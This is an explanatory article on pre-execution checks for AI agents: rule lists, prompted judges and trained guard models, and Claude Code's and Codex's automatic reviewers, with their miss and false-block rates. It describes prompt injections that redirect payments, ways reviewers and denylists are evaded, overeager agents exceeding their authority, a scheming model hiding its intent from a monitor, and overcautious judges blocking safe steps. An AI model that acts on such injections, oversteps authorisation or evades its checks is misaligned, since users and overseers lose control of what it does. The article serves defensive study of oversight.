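# Reliability of evaluator models and risk classifiers that check AI agents' planned actions before execution

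## What a check before execution does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. An agent's error can delete a file or send money to the wrong place, and some of these effects are permanent. Many developers therefore use an evaluator, a component that checks the agent's proposed actions before they run. The evaluator may be a set of fixed rules, a general-purpose language model with written instructions for judging actions, or a guard model, which is a language model trained specifically for that job.

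In the older arrangement, the user reads each proposed action and clicks to approve it, which becomes tiring. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A permission classifier is an evaluator that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. By November 2026, Claude Code started interactive sessions with one running by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Doing better than a user who has stopped reading is a low standard, and it is harder to establish how far anyone can rely on an evaluator where a mistake would be serious.

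### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its complete arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

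Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a short session in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests in the shell and gets three failures. It then reads two files, edits one, and reruns the tests. They all pass, and the model ends with a text message.

The evaluator checks an action after the agent has written it out in full but before the harness executes it. If the evaluator approves the action, the harness runs the call. If it blocks the action, the harness returns a rejection message in place of the tool's result. The model then typically reports that it could not proceed or tries another approach, which may be similar to the blocked one.

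Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the approved invoice from Harlow Printing, a supplier. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a single call to the payment tool, with Harlow Printing as the recipient, an account ending in 4471 and an amount of £1,840. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports on a live trial in which BILL, Visa and Billtrust let AI agents pay approved invoices like this one from start to finish. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agents that plan before they act, includes a bill payment task that the agent passes only if exactly the right amount goes to the right account. The payment is a useful case because a harmful call may differ from a harmless one by only four digits of the account number.

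### What the evaluator sees and what it can answer

An evaluator is a function with four inputs:

verdict = E(u, T, h, a)

Here u is the user's request, T is the descriptions of the available tools, h is the history of earlier actions and their results, and a is the candidate action. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the check on a single step this way, and *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inputs for its trained guard model. For the Harlow payment, u shows that the user wants an invoice paid, T shows whether the tool sends money immediately or only drafts a transfer, and h shows where the account number came from.

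Zheng and colleagues also distinguish whether the context contains a source of risk from whether the action is unsafe. If an invoice contains a malicious note but the agent ignores it and pays the registered account, the check should allow the payment.

Real evaluators often receive only part of the full set of inputs. The one in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the tool's declared format, notes on its effects and the complete arguments of the proposed call, but none of the agent's reasoning. Codex sends its reviewer the planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Claude Code leaves tool results out of its classifier requests because hostile text usually arrives through them. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the classifier cannot always tell whether the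 agent looked a value up or invented it. For example, a classifier that never sees an invoice cannot check the agent's number against the one printed on it.

The simplest checks either allow or block an action. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a block ends the whole task. The check also fails closed, meaning that a timeout, a crash or an unreadable answer from the evaluator ends the task too.

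Ending the whole task is excessive when only one part of it is bad. If the agent copies a fraudulent account number from a note on the invoice, the user still wants Harlow paid. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that can give a third answer, a request for revision. The guard explains what is wrong, the agent rewrites the step, and the guard checks the new version, up to a fixed number of attempts. In a test with malicious instructions in tool results and Qwen3-32B as the agent, the earlier ToolSafe system held the attack success rate (the share of attempts that end in the harmful action) to 10.15%, but the agent finished the legitimate task only 15.96% of the time. With the new guard, the figures were 6.05% and 61.59%. ToolSafe's guard inside the same revision loop left task completion at 0.59%, so the loop alone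 does not explain the gain, and what the guard tells the agent seems to matter a good deal.

The harness also needs to enforce the verdict by withholding the call, because an agent can read a warning and carry on. Sun and colleagues tested existing guards whose outputs went back into the agent's context. On average, the guards recognised 58.57% of the attacks, and fewer than 37.26% of those were unsuccessful.

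*OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The guard labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, so it can block harmless actions that are unrelated to the request as well as unsafe ones. After either kind of refusal, the agent gets brief feedback and proposes a new action from the same state.

The evaluator's remaining option is to ask a person. This suits the case where the account on Harlow's invoice differs from the one in the company's supplier register and the evaluator's inputs don't show which is right. In practice such referrals can be rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 720 actions that Codex proposed to take outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it may act freely. The reviewer approved 713 and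 refused seven. The agent found a safer route for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

Research on automated judges began with text and later turned to actions. Llama Guard (2023) classified a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that its verdict on a destructive shell command therefore depends on the surrounding wording, not on the command being irreversible. ToolEmu (2023) used one language model to imitate an agent's tools and another to grade the risks. R-Judge (2024) tested how well models judge records of finished agent sessions. On that test, Zheng and colleagues measured 48.4% accuracy for Llama Guard 3 and 91.8% for GPT-5.4.

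### Whole plans and single steps

An evaluator can read the agent's entire plan once, before anything runs, or it can read each tool call as it comes up. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the whole-plan arrangement, in which one model writes out all the steps and a verifier inspects them before an executor starts work.

A check on the whole plan can detect a missing step. In *Soteria* (2026), the agent writes its plan as a small program, and a verifier tests every path through that program against formal rules. It rejects one plan to cancel a flight booking because the rules require a No-Flown check before the cancellation, and no path contains one. An evaluator that sees only the cancellation call could catch the same fault, but it would need the rule and a complete history of the agent's earlier actions.

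A plan usually doesn't include the specific values its steps will use. "Pay the account on the invoice" may seem reasonable before the agent opens the invoice and finds out which account that is. *Soteria* handles part of this problem by postponing some checks. When the plan hands a computation to a language model, the verifier assumes that the result will have a stated property, and the system tests that property when the plan runs.

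A step-level evaluator has access to the actual recipient, account and amount. But five payments may each look ordinary and together exceed what the user would have approved, and the evaluator will detect this only if it adds up the payments.

A developer can use both. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the language model as an untrusted planner. The system should check the plan against explicit policies, optionally with a second model as critic, and still restrict what each tool can access. Claude Code lets a user approve a plan and then has its permission classifier check the steps. Separating the two checks is sensible because a user who approves a plan to pay Harlow hasn't approved whatever account number the agent finds while carrying it out.

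### Two error rates

Every verdict of allow or block can be wrong in one of two directions. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, covers harmful actions that get through:

miss rate = harmful actions approved ÷ all harmful actions

The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, covers acceptable actions that do not:

false-block rate = acceptable actions blocked ÷ all acceptable actions

Take ten separate proposals from an agent whose user has asked it to pay one approved Harlow invoice for £1,840.

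| Proposed action | Should it run? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yes | Allow |
| Look up Harlow in the supplier register | Yes | Allow |
| Pay £1,840 to Harlow's registered account | Yes | Block |
| Save the receipt | Yes | Allow |
| Mark the invoice as paid | Yes | Allow |
| Send the receipt to the user | Yes | Allow |
| Pay Harlow £18,400 | No | Block |
| Pay £1,840 to an account named only in a note on the invoice | No | Block |
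| Pay a second Harlow invoice that nobody has approved | No | Allow |
| Delete Harlow's old payment records | No | Block |

Of ten planned actions, four should not run, and the evaluator approves one of them, so its miss rate is 1/4, or 25%. The other six are acceptable, and it blocks one, so its false-block rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but that figure doesn't distinguish misses from false blocks. An evaluator that approved everything would have an accuracy of 60% and a miss rate of 100%.

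The miss rate is a share of harmful actions, while the false-block rate is a share of acceptable ones, which are far more common in ordinary use. If 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, the same evaluator lets through two or three of them and blocks 1,665 acceptable ones. Developers are therefore under pressure to push the false-block rate very low, and may be tempted to accept more misses in exchange. Small samples also make the measured rates less reliable. With four harmful actions in the test, one different verdict moves the miss rate by 25 percentage points.

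Requests for revision and referrals to a person also stop the action from running, so these formulas count them as blocks. A referral requires a person's attention, whereas Anthropic says a false block in Claude Code usually makes the agent retry once. The formulas don't measure this difference or the severity of a miss, so allowing a mistaken payment of £5 counts the same as allowing one of £50,000.

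### Why an agent proposes a harmful action

Of the four causes Anthropic lists, its classifier most directly targets overeagerness and honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to pay one Harlow invoice finds two more in the folder and pays those too. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to a computing cluster. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving and have no hostile reasoning behind them.

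An agent makes an honest mistake when it has its facts wrong. For example, it might choose the wrong one of two suppliers called Harlow, or believe the live payment system is a test copy.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an attempt to redirect the agent through content that has no authority to give it orders. Sun and colleagues distinguish indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in a tool's output, from direct injection, where the attacker adds it to the user's own request. Attackers seldom have access to that request, so the direct form serves mainly as a stress test.

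Zhou and colleagues tried the indirect form on a banking assistant, using an invoice with a note meant to divert the payment. In one run, the assistant chose the attacker's payee over the real vendor and filled in a payment method. It then stopped and asked the user to confirm, as its standing instructions required, and the run ended without a payment. The assistant had already been fooled, so the outcome would have depended on whether the user noticed the wrong name in a routine confirmation request.

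The fourth cause is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. In its account of Claude Code's auto mode, which launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on their reviewer to stop such a model. A model that hides its intentions can write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

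All four causes can produce the same tool call, and Anthropic concludes that the defence in each case is to block it. The verdict is the same, but the evidence an evaluator needs depends on the cause. It can detect overeagerness by reading the request closely. It may not be able to detect an honest mistake without outside facts, such as a supplier register. With an injection, the text that would explain the strange account number could also mislead the evaluator.

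### How a check fails

Some failures occur without an attacker. The second Harlow invoice in the table names a known supplier and a plausible sum, and the evaluator misjudges it. Better rules, better training data or a more capable model may reduce such errors.

Hostile input can also cause an evaluator to misjudge an action it would otherwise have judged correctly. If the evaluator reads an invoice, for example, whoever wrote it can include text meant to mislead the evaluator as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attack tests found cases in which their reviewer could be misled into approving commands that the user had not approved. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker chooses the inputs and can keep trying until one works.

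A correct verdict can become outdated before the action runs. Suppose the evaluator approves a payment of £1,840 to Harlow's registered account, and somebody then changes the account listed under Harlow's name before the payment runs. Security engineers call this interval the check-to-use gap. A more accurate evaluator would not have helped, because the evaluator was right when it approved the payment. The system that carries out the action has to provide the protection. Claude Code has a safeguard of this sort for one case. Anthropic notes that it can deny a call if a hook, a script that the user attaches to the agent's loop, alters the call after the server has reviewed it.

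## How rules, prompted judges and trained guard models reach a verdict

How an evaluator reaches its verdict largely determines which errors it makes. Rules compare a proposed action with patterns written in advance. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that follows a written policy, while a guard model relies on the labelled examples it was trained on. Many systems combine these methods, using rules for the clear cases and a model for the rest.

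### Rules

According to Chen and Lin (2026) in *One Goal, Many Commands*, coding agents usually check shell commands against lists. The harness first compares the command with a denylist and rejects any match. An allowlist then lets through plainly harmless commands, such as reading an ordinary file. Anything on neither list goes to the user or, in some newer agents, to a language model. The rules in these lists match the command's text, either by the word it begins with or by a wildcard pattern.

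The text of a command is a poor guide to what it does. Suppose a company wants to stop its agent from deleting payment records, so it blocks every tool call that contains the word "delete". The rule blocks a harmless search of the help pages for "how to delete a duplicate invoice". It also allows a call that replaces the records file with a blank page, which destroys the records just the same. The company can add a rule for blank pages, but only if someone thinks of that case.

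To find out how often people miss such cases, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects. They had a language model propose other commands with the same effect as the ones each list blocks, then ran the proposals in a sandbox and checked what they did to the files. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they were meant to block. Some developers had overlooked little-known commands, and others had deliberately left out commands with many legitimate uses. By one of Chen and Lin's estimates, a complete list would need an average of 217 more commands. They tested only file operations, so the figures don't cover commands that use the network.

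Rules also tend to be based on past incidents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) presents a blocklist in which every pattern traces to a type of incident, such as the 2021 attack on the software company Codecov. Such a list is easy to justify and audit, but it offers little protection against methods that nobody has recorded yet.

A checker can do better by parsing the command. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one that rewrites a shell command into a standard form and parses it into a tree, which separates the program from its options and from the files it acts on. The checker then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the kind of operation, the files involved, any match with known dangerous patterns, and suspicious structure. It adds them up with fixed weights that sum to one:

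score = w₁ × operation + w₂ × files + w₃ × pattern + w₄ × structure

It allows a command that scores below a lower threshold and blocks one that reaches an upper threshold. A command in between goes to a language model, unless one piece of evidence is strong enough to justify a block. A file's score depends on what the command does with it. Reading the file that names the installed version of Linux scores low, while writing to a start-up file in the same protected directory scores high. A rule that matched only the directory's name would treat the two alike. The total score is a heuristic that Liu and colleagues tuned on sample commands, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of harm.

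Studies of evaluators often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the evaluator blocked, or one minus the miss rate.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On its main test set, CARE reached an F1 of 85.64% with a false-block rate of 0.91%, and took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average. With its language model switched off, it reached 84.99% in 0.34 milliseconds. The best of the other rule-based checkers reached an F1 of 72.62%, and the guards that relied on language models took between 17 and 460 milliseconds. If the test set holds equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, these figures imply that CARE missed about 24% of the harmful ones.

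CARE receives the command and some information about file paths, but not the user's request. Rules typically have this limitation. In the Harlow task, a rule can cap payments at £2,000 or restrict them to accounts in the supplier register, and it will apply that restriction every time. But the second invoice may satisfy both conditions, and nothing in the payment call shows that the user approved only the first invoice.

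Language models can also write the rules. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a model that identifies a risk writes a small Python program to detect it. The system merges the program with any similar one in its library and runs the result in a sandbox. A separate auditing step looks for ten common classes of software weakness and repairs any it finds. The system discards a program that still fails after three rounds.

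The audit was necessary because, on average, more than 20% of the new programs had vulnerabilities, even though they were meant to make an agent safer. Among the programs that DeepSeek wrote for programming tasks, the audit reduced the share with vulnerabilities from 44.78% to 8.20%. A language model counted the vulnerabilities both times, so neither figure includes any that it cannot recognise.

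### Prompted judges

A prompted judge can take the user's request into account. Claude Code's permission classifier is a prompted judge that works in two stages. Zheng and colleagues print the full instructions they gave general-purpose models in their single-step tests. The model receives all the inputs and first writes four to seven sentences on where the action's information came from, whether the action serves a legitimate goal, what would happen if it ran, and whether that outcome stays within the user's task. It then judges the action safe or unsafe and names the source of any risk. Under these instructions, a sensitive tool is not automatically unsafe.

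A developer can change a prompted judge's policy by editing its prompt, without retraining the model. A judge that reads the instruction "pay the approved invoice" has at least the information it needs to question a second payment.

Prompted judges often block too much. *ToolSafe* tested GPT-4o on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking while reading content that may contain prompt injections. GPT-4o caught all 352 harmful steps, but its accuracy of 55.74% means that it also flagged 540 of the 868 safe ones (62%). Models often called a step unsafe because the history contained an injection, even if the agent had ignored it. A more lenient prompt might not solve this, because GPT-4o missed 40% of the harmful steps from another benchmark, ASB.

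Newer models have improved on some of these tests. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and measured 93.9% accuracy on the AgentDojo steps. Its accuracy was only 68.8% on 416 steps from AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious requests such as fraud. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught all 210 harmful steps but also flagged 130 of the 206 safe ones.

Executable checks can reduce false alarms from an overcautious judge. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assess 252 agent records from R-Judge, first alone and then with their library of audited programs. Going by the published percentages, it flagged 91 of the 97 safe records alone and 53 with the library. It missed almost no unsafe records either way. But the system built the library while working through the same 252 records, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

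A guard's performance also depends on its underlying model. Yang and colleagues ran one existing guard, AGrail, with four models, and its F1 on AgentHarm ranged from 0.18 to 0.50. A developer who swaps the underlying model therefore has to measure the error rates again, even if the policy is unchanged.

### Safiron, a guard for whole plans

A guard model needs many labelled examples of harmful behaviour, and these are rare in real logs. Huang, Hua and colleagues generate them instead in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (2025). Their guard, Safiron, is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a complete plan before any of it runs. An adapter first converts plans from different agents into one format. Safiron then labels the plan harmless or risky, assigns one of eight risk categories, such as privacy violation or financial loss, and gives a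 short explanation.

To make the training data, a language model writes a user request and a harmless plan from a description of an environment and its tools. A model then inserts a risk in one of four ways. It may alter a single step, so that a plan to pay Harlow £1,840 pays £18,400. It may replace several consecutive steps. It may cut the plan short and add a harmful ending, such as sending the supplier list to a stranger. Or it may replace the middle and keep the original last step, so that the plan still ends by marking the invoice as paid. Another model scores each altered plan on five criteria, including whether it still makes sense, and a filter removes the poor ones.

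Safiron first learns to imitate labelled answers, then trains by reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each example several times, a reward function scores the answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A correct verdict on a harmless plan earns 1 point. On a risky plan, a correct verdict earns 1 point with the right category and 0.5 with the wrong one. Any other answer earns nothing.

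The mix of training data mattered more than the amount. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of harmful plans in the training data from 25% to 80%, detection of harmful plans rose by 15 to 20 percentage points. Going from 2,000 examples to 10,000 often added only 2 to 5 points.

Huang and colleagues tested Safiron on their own benchmark, Pre-Exec Bench, which contains 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. Eight open models wrote the plans and inserted the risks, and all three reviewers had to approve each pair. Safiron caught 97.3% of the risky plans, and its overall accuracy of 94.9% means that it flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. (The paper calls the 97.3% figure "harmful detection precision", but by its definition this is recall.) Safiron named the right category for 64.6% of the risky plans it caught. GPT-5 caught 99.0% of the risky plans, but its overall accuracy of 42.5%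 means that it flagged about 95% of the harmless ones.

The gap between the two models probably overstates Safiron's advantage. Language models inserted risks into its training plans and the test plans in the same four ways, and GPT-5 had no comparable training. The risk categories are also broad. A strict reader could find one of them, insufficient logging, in almost any plan.

The benchmark was not entirely separate from training either, although Huang and colleagues describe it as held out. They trained one of their filters for training data on the reviewers' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep. This seems to have mattered little, since accuracy in a trial with 4,000 examples was 93.9% without any filter and 95.1% with this one.

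A harder test used plans from two multi-agent systems. For each system, there were 50 harmless plans and 50 that two human experts had edited to be harmful. With its adapter, Safiron classified over 90% of the plans correctly, somewhat below its result on Pre-Exec Bench. It did much worse on single steps, which it was not trained to judge. *ToolSafe* found that Safiron caught only 31.81% of the harmful steps from AgentHarm and 56.25% of those from AgentDojo.

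### TS-Guard and StepGuard, guards for single steps

TS-Guard, the 7-billion-parameter guard model in *ToolSafe*, answers three questions about each proposed tool call. It decides whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack in the history, and whether the call itself is safe, controversial or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, each wrong answer costs a third of the reward:

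reward = 1 − ⅓ × (number of wrong answers)

Training on all three questions gave a higher F1 and fewer false blocks than training on the last one alone. TS-Guard's accuracy was 91.72% on steps from AgentDojo, 84.81% on AgentHarm and 94.97% on ASB. The ASB result is the easiest to explain, because the training data included three of that benchmark's ten subject areas and the test used the other seven.

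The extra answers also help the agent. In a test with injected instructions, attacks succeeded 26.04% of the time when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7.00% of the time when it received the guard's full output.

Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard to address a weakness in such training data. If every example with a malicious note in the history is unsafe, a guard can learn to react to the note and ignore what the agent does about it. Their data generator therefore produces examples in groups. Each group starts with a session in which the agent makes exactly one designated unsafe decision, such as paying the account in a note on the Harlow invoice. The generator keeps everything before that decision and produces two safe continuations. In one, the agent declines to act, and in the other, it recognises the risk and continues safely, for example by paying Harlow's registered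 account. The group also includes a separate, ordinary session with the same tools and no attack, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the payment tool itself as a warning sign.

A rule-based check and a language model then review each group. In one batch about prompt injection, 1,630 of 5,250 groups passed both. StepGuard, which has 4 billion parameters, learned from 3,000 examples by imitation and another 4,000 by reinforcement learning. A correct verdict earns 0.5 points, and naming the right risk category as well earns another 0.5.

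After the imitation stage, the model labelled 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones, which amounts to a false-block rate of about 31%. Zheng and colleagues corrected this with a variant of GRPO that they call Balance-GRPO. In ordinary GRPO, each answer gets an advantage A, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A larger advantage produces a larger change to the model. Balance-GRPO multiplies it by two weights:

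A′ = c × ω × A

The weight c corrects for unequal numbers. It equals the number of examples in the batch divided by twice the number that share this example's label, within fixed limits. The weight ω depends on the accuracy gap Δ, which is the model's current accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones:

- for a safe example, ω = 1 + λ × max(−Δ, 0)
- for an unsafe example, ω = 1 + λ × max(Δ, 0)

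Zheng and colleagues set λ to 2, measure Δ from a target value, ignore very small gaps and cap large ones. Suppose the target is zero and the model correctly classifies 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe ones. Then Δ is −0.2, safe examples get a weight of 1.4, and unsafe examples keep a weight of 1. As the model improves on safe examples, their weight falls back towards 1.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, Balance-GRPO narrowed the gap between the two accuracies from 13.0 points to 8.0. Fixed weights narrowed it to 7.9 points, but with a miss rate of 22.5% and a false-block rate of 14.6%, compared with 13.6% and 21.6% for Balance-GRPO. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, so the choice between them depends on which error does more harm.

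The final model did well against much larger ones on single steps:

| Model | AgentDojo steps: accuracy / F1 (%) | AgentHarm steps: accuracy / F1 (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard (4B) | 95.7 / 93.0 | 73.8 / 75.2 | 84.8 |
| TS-Guard (7B) | 91.7 / 83.5 | 76.2 / 76.4 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9 / 90.3 | 68.8 / 76.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.0 / 26.1 | 82.2 / 82.3 | 77.6 |
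| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 71.1 / 0.0 | 80.0 / 77.3 | 75.6 |
| Safiron (8B) | 76.8 / 56.5 | 53.8 / 34.2 | 65.3 |

StepGuard has higher average accuracy than GPT-5.4, but it is not the safer choice on every benchmark. Judging by its scores, it missed about a fifth of the harmful steps in AgentHarm, while GPT-5.4 missed none.

Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard as a guard for a working agent. They used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks. Averaged over both, StepGuard reduced the attack success rate by 77.3% relative to the unguarded agent, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. StepGuard performed much better on AgentDojo, where attack success dropped from 25.1% to 1.2% and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks. On AgentDyn, attack success dropped from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task completion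 fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, roughly 7% of the total time for an AgentDojo task.

### Why rankings change between benchmarks

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are content-safety models, trained to recognise harmful text. They have the two highest accuracies in the table on AgentHarm steps, where the user's request is often openly malicious. In AgentDojo, a harmful step may be a politely worded bank transfer that is harmful only because the user never asked for it. Qwen3Guard caught none of AgentDojo's harmful steps, but its accuracy was still 71.1% because that is the share of safe steps in the test.

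How a guard ranks against others also depends on its training data. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful requests to StepGuard's training data, its accuracy on AgentHarm steps rose by 8.3 points, which would put it level with Llama Guard 3. Its F1 on AgentDojo steps fell by only 0.2 points.

Even results on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Yang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.18 on AgentHarm for ShieldAgent, an earlier guard model, while Zheng and colleagues report about 0.70 and *ToolSafe* reports 0.83. Yang and colleagues judged 352 whole tasks, whereas the other two studies judged single steps. Those two also treated controversial steps differently: *ToolSafe* counted them as unsafe in this comparison, and Zheng and colleagues left them out. A developer choosing a guard would learn more by testing candidates on a few hundred labelled actions from their own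 agent than from any of these three figures.

### What synthetic training data leave untested

Some evidence suggests that guards can learn more than the patterns in their training data. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two sources of risk and tested it on six others. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight. They also checked 100 records from an NVIDIA dataset by hand, and StepGuard classified 82 correctly. Its false-block rate on those records was 24% and its miss rate was 12%, very different from its results on AgentDojo.

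Some of the remaining errors are ones that the matched examples should have prevented. Zheng and colleagues sorted 307 false blocks by cause. Harmless use of a sensitive tool accounted for 43.6%, and suspicious material that the agent had handled safely accounted for another 25.7%. The 268 misses had more varied causes, including overlooked malicious intent, misunderstood tools and violations of authorisation or privacy.

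The generated data also reflect their makers' assumptions about how agents fail. One model, GLM-5.1, planned StepGuard's sessions, simulated the tools, labelled the steps and did the final quality review, so a kind of failure it overlooks can be missed at every stage. About 63% of the pool concerns indirect prompt injection. Zheng and colleagues count eight risk sources in the pool, all of them outside the agent, such as malicious tools, unreliable information and harmful requests. Some examples show an agent exceeding its authorised scope, but the pool has no separate category for overeager actions that nothing in the agent's surroundings provoked.

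The generator also keeps only planned sessions with exactly one designated unsafe decision. This makes the labels clear, but it excludes cases such as the five payments that are excessive only in total. A guard trained this way has had little chance to learn to stop such a series.

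## How Claude Code and Codex approve actions automatically

Safiron, TS-Guard and StepGuard are research models that their developers tested mainly on benchmarks. Claude Code and Codex use prompted judges on real users' work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for them. In both products, fixed rules settle most cases without the judge, so its error rate covers only some of the agent's actions.

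### One command in Claude Code's auto mode

In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and often exists both on the user's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects those that match a pattern and proposes a shell command to delete them.

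Claude Code first compares each action with fixed rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action, and an ask rule sends it to the user. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, neither the classifier nor the user's instructions to the agent can override a deny rule. Allow rules then let through read-only tools, such as file search, and specific commands that the user has chosen to trust. Auto mode ignores any allow rule that it recognises as broad enough to approve almost anything, such as one for every Python program. Otherwise, the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands.

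Edits to files inside the project directory also run without the classifier. Anthropic reasons that the user can review them through version control and that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a check.

The branch deletion is a shell command that no rule covers, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for its own action.

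The classifier starts with a fast filter, in which a model answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. It compares the command with more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security and skipping review, then looks for an exception and checks whether the user asked for the action. The classifier is instructed to judge what a command does, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script's contents.

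Deleting the branches is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so the classifier should block the command. A more specific request could change the verdict. According to Anthropic's documentation, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A few stricter rules, such as the built-in ban on sending private data to outside destinations, apply even if the user requests the action.

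When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the session.

An agent can also delegate part of its task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. There, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything they ask for would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the handover, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user said. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the results come back, but can then only add a warning.

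### Why the reasoning step misses more

Anthropic tested the fast filter alone and then the whole classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

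The reasoning step receives only the actions the filter flags. It can release a flagged action but can't catch one the filter let through. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-block rate and only raise the miss rate, however well it reasons.

The published rates show how selective it is. Let m₁ be the filter's miss rate and r the share of correctly flagged actions that the reasoning step releases. The miss rate of the whole classifier is then

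m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × r

The reasoning step distinguishes fairly well between harmless and overeager actions. On ordinary traffic, it cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, so it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged. It also released about 11% of the flagged overeager actions, which raised the miss rate for all overeager actions from 6.6% to 17% (0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × r, where r is the share released).

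The reasoning step reduces false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. Many users would probably switch the classifier off if it wrongly blocked 850. But with the reasoning step, about nine of the 52 overeager actions get through, compared with three or four with the filter alone.

Both miss rates are imprecise because they are based on only 52 cases. These cases may also be easier to detect than average, because each was an action that an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

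In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence as the user's consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Careful reasoning may make this error more likely, since it gives the model more opportunity to produce a justification. Anthropic tried changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. It also tried a classifier that received only tool calls, which had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

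Anthropic considers the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

### What has changed since March

These rates date from March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November it ran on Claude Sonnet 5, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). That paper re-tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with explicit rules about what the user had authorised.

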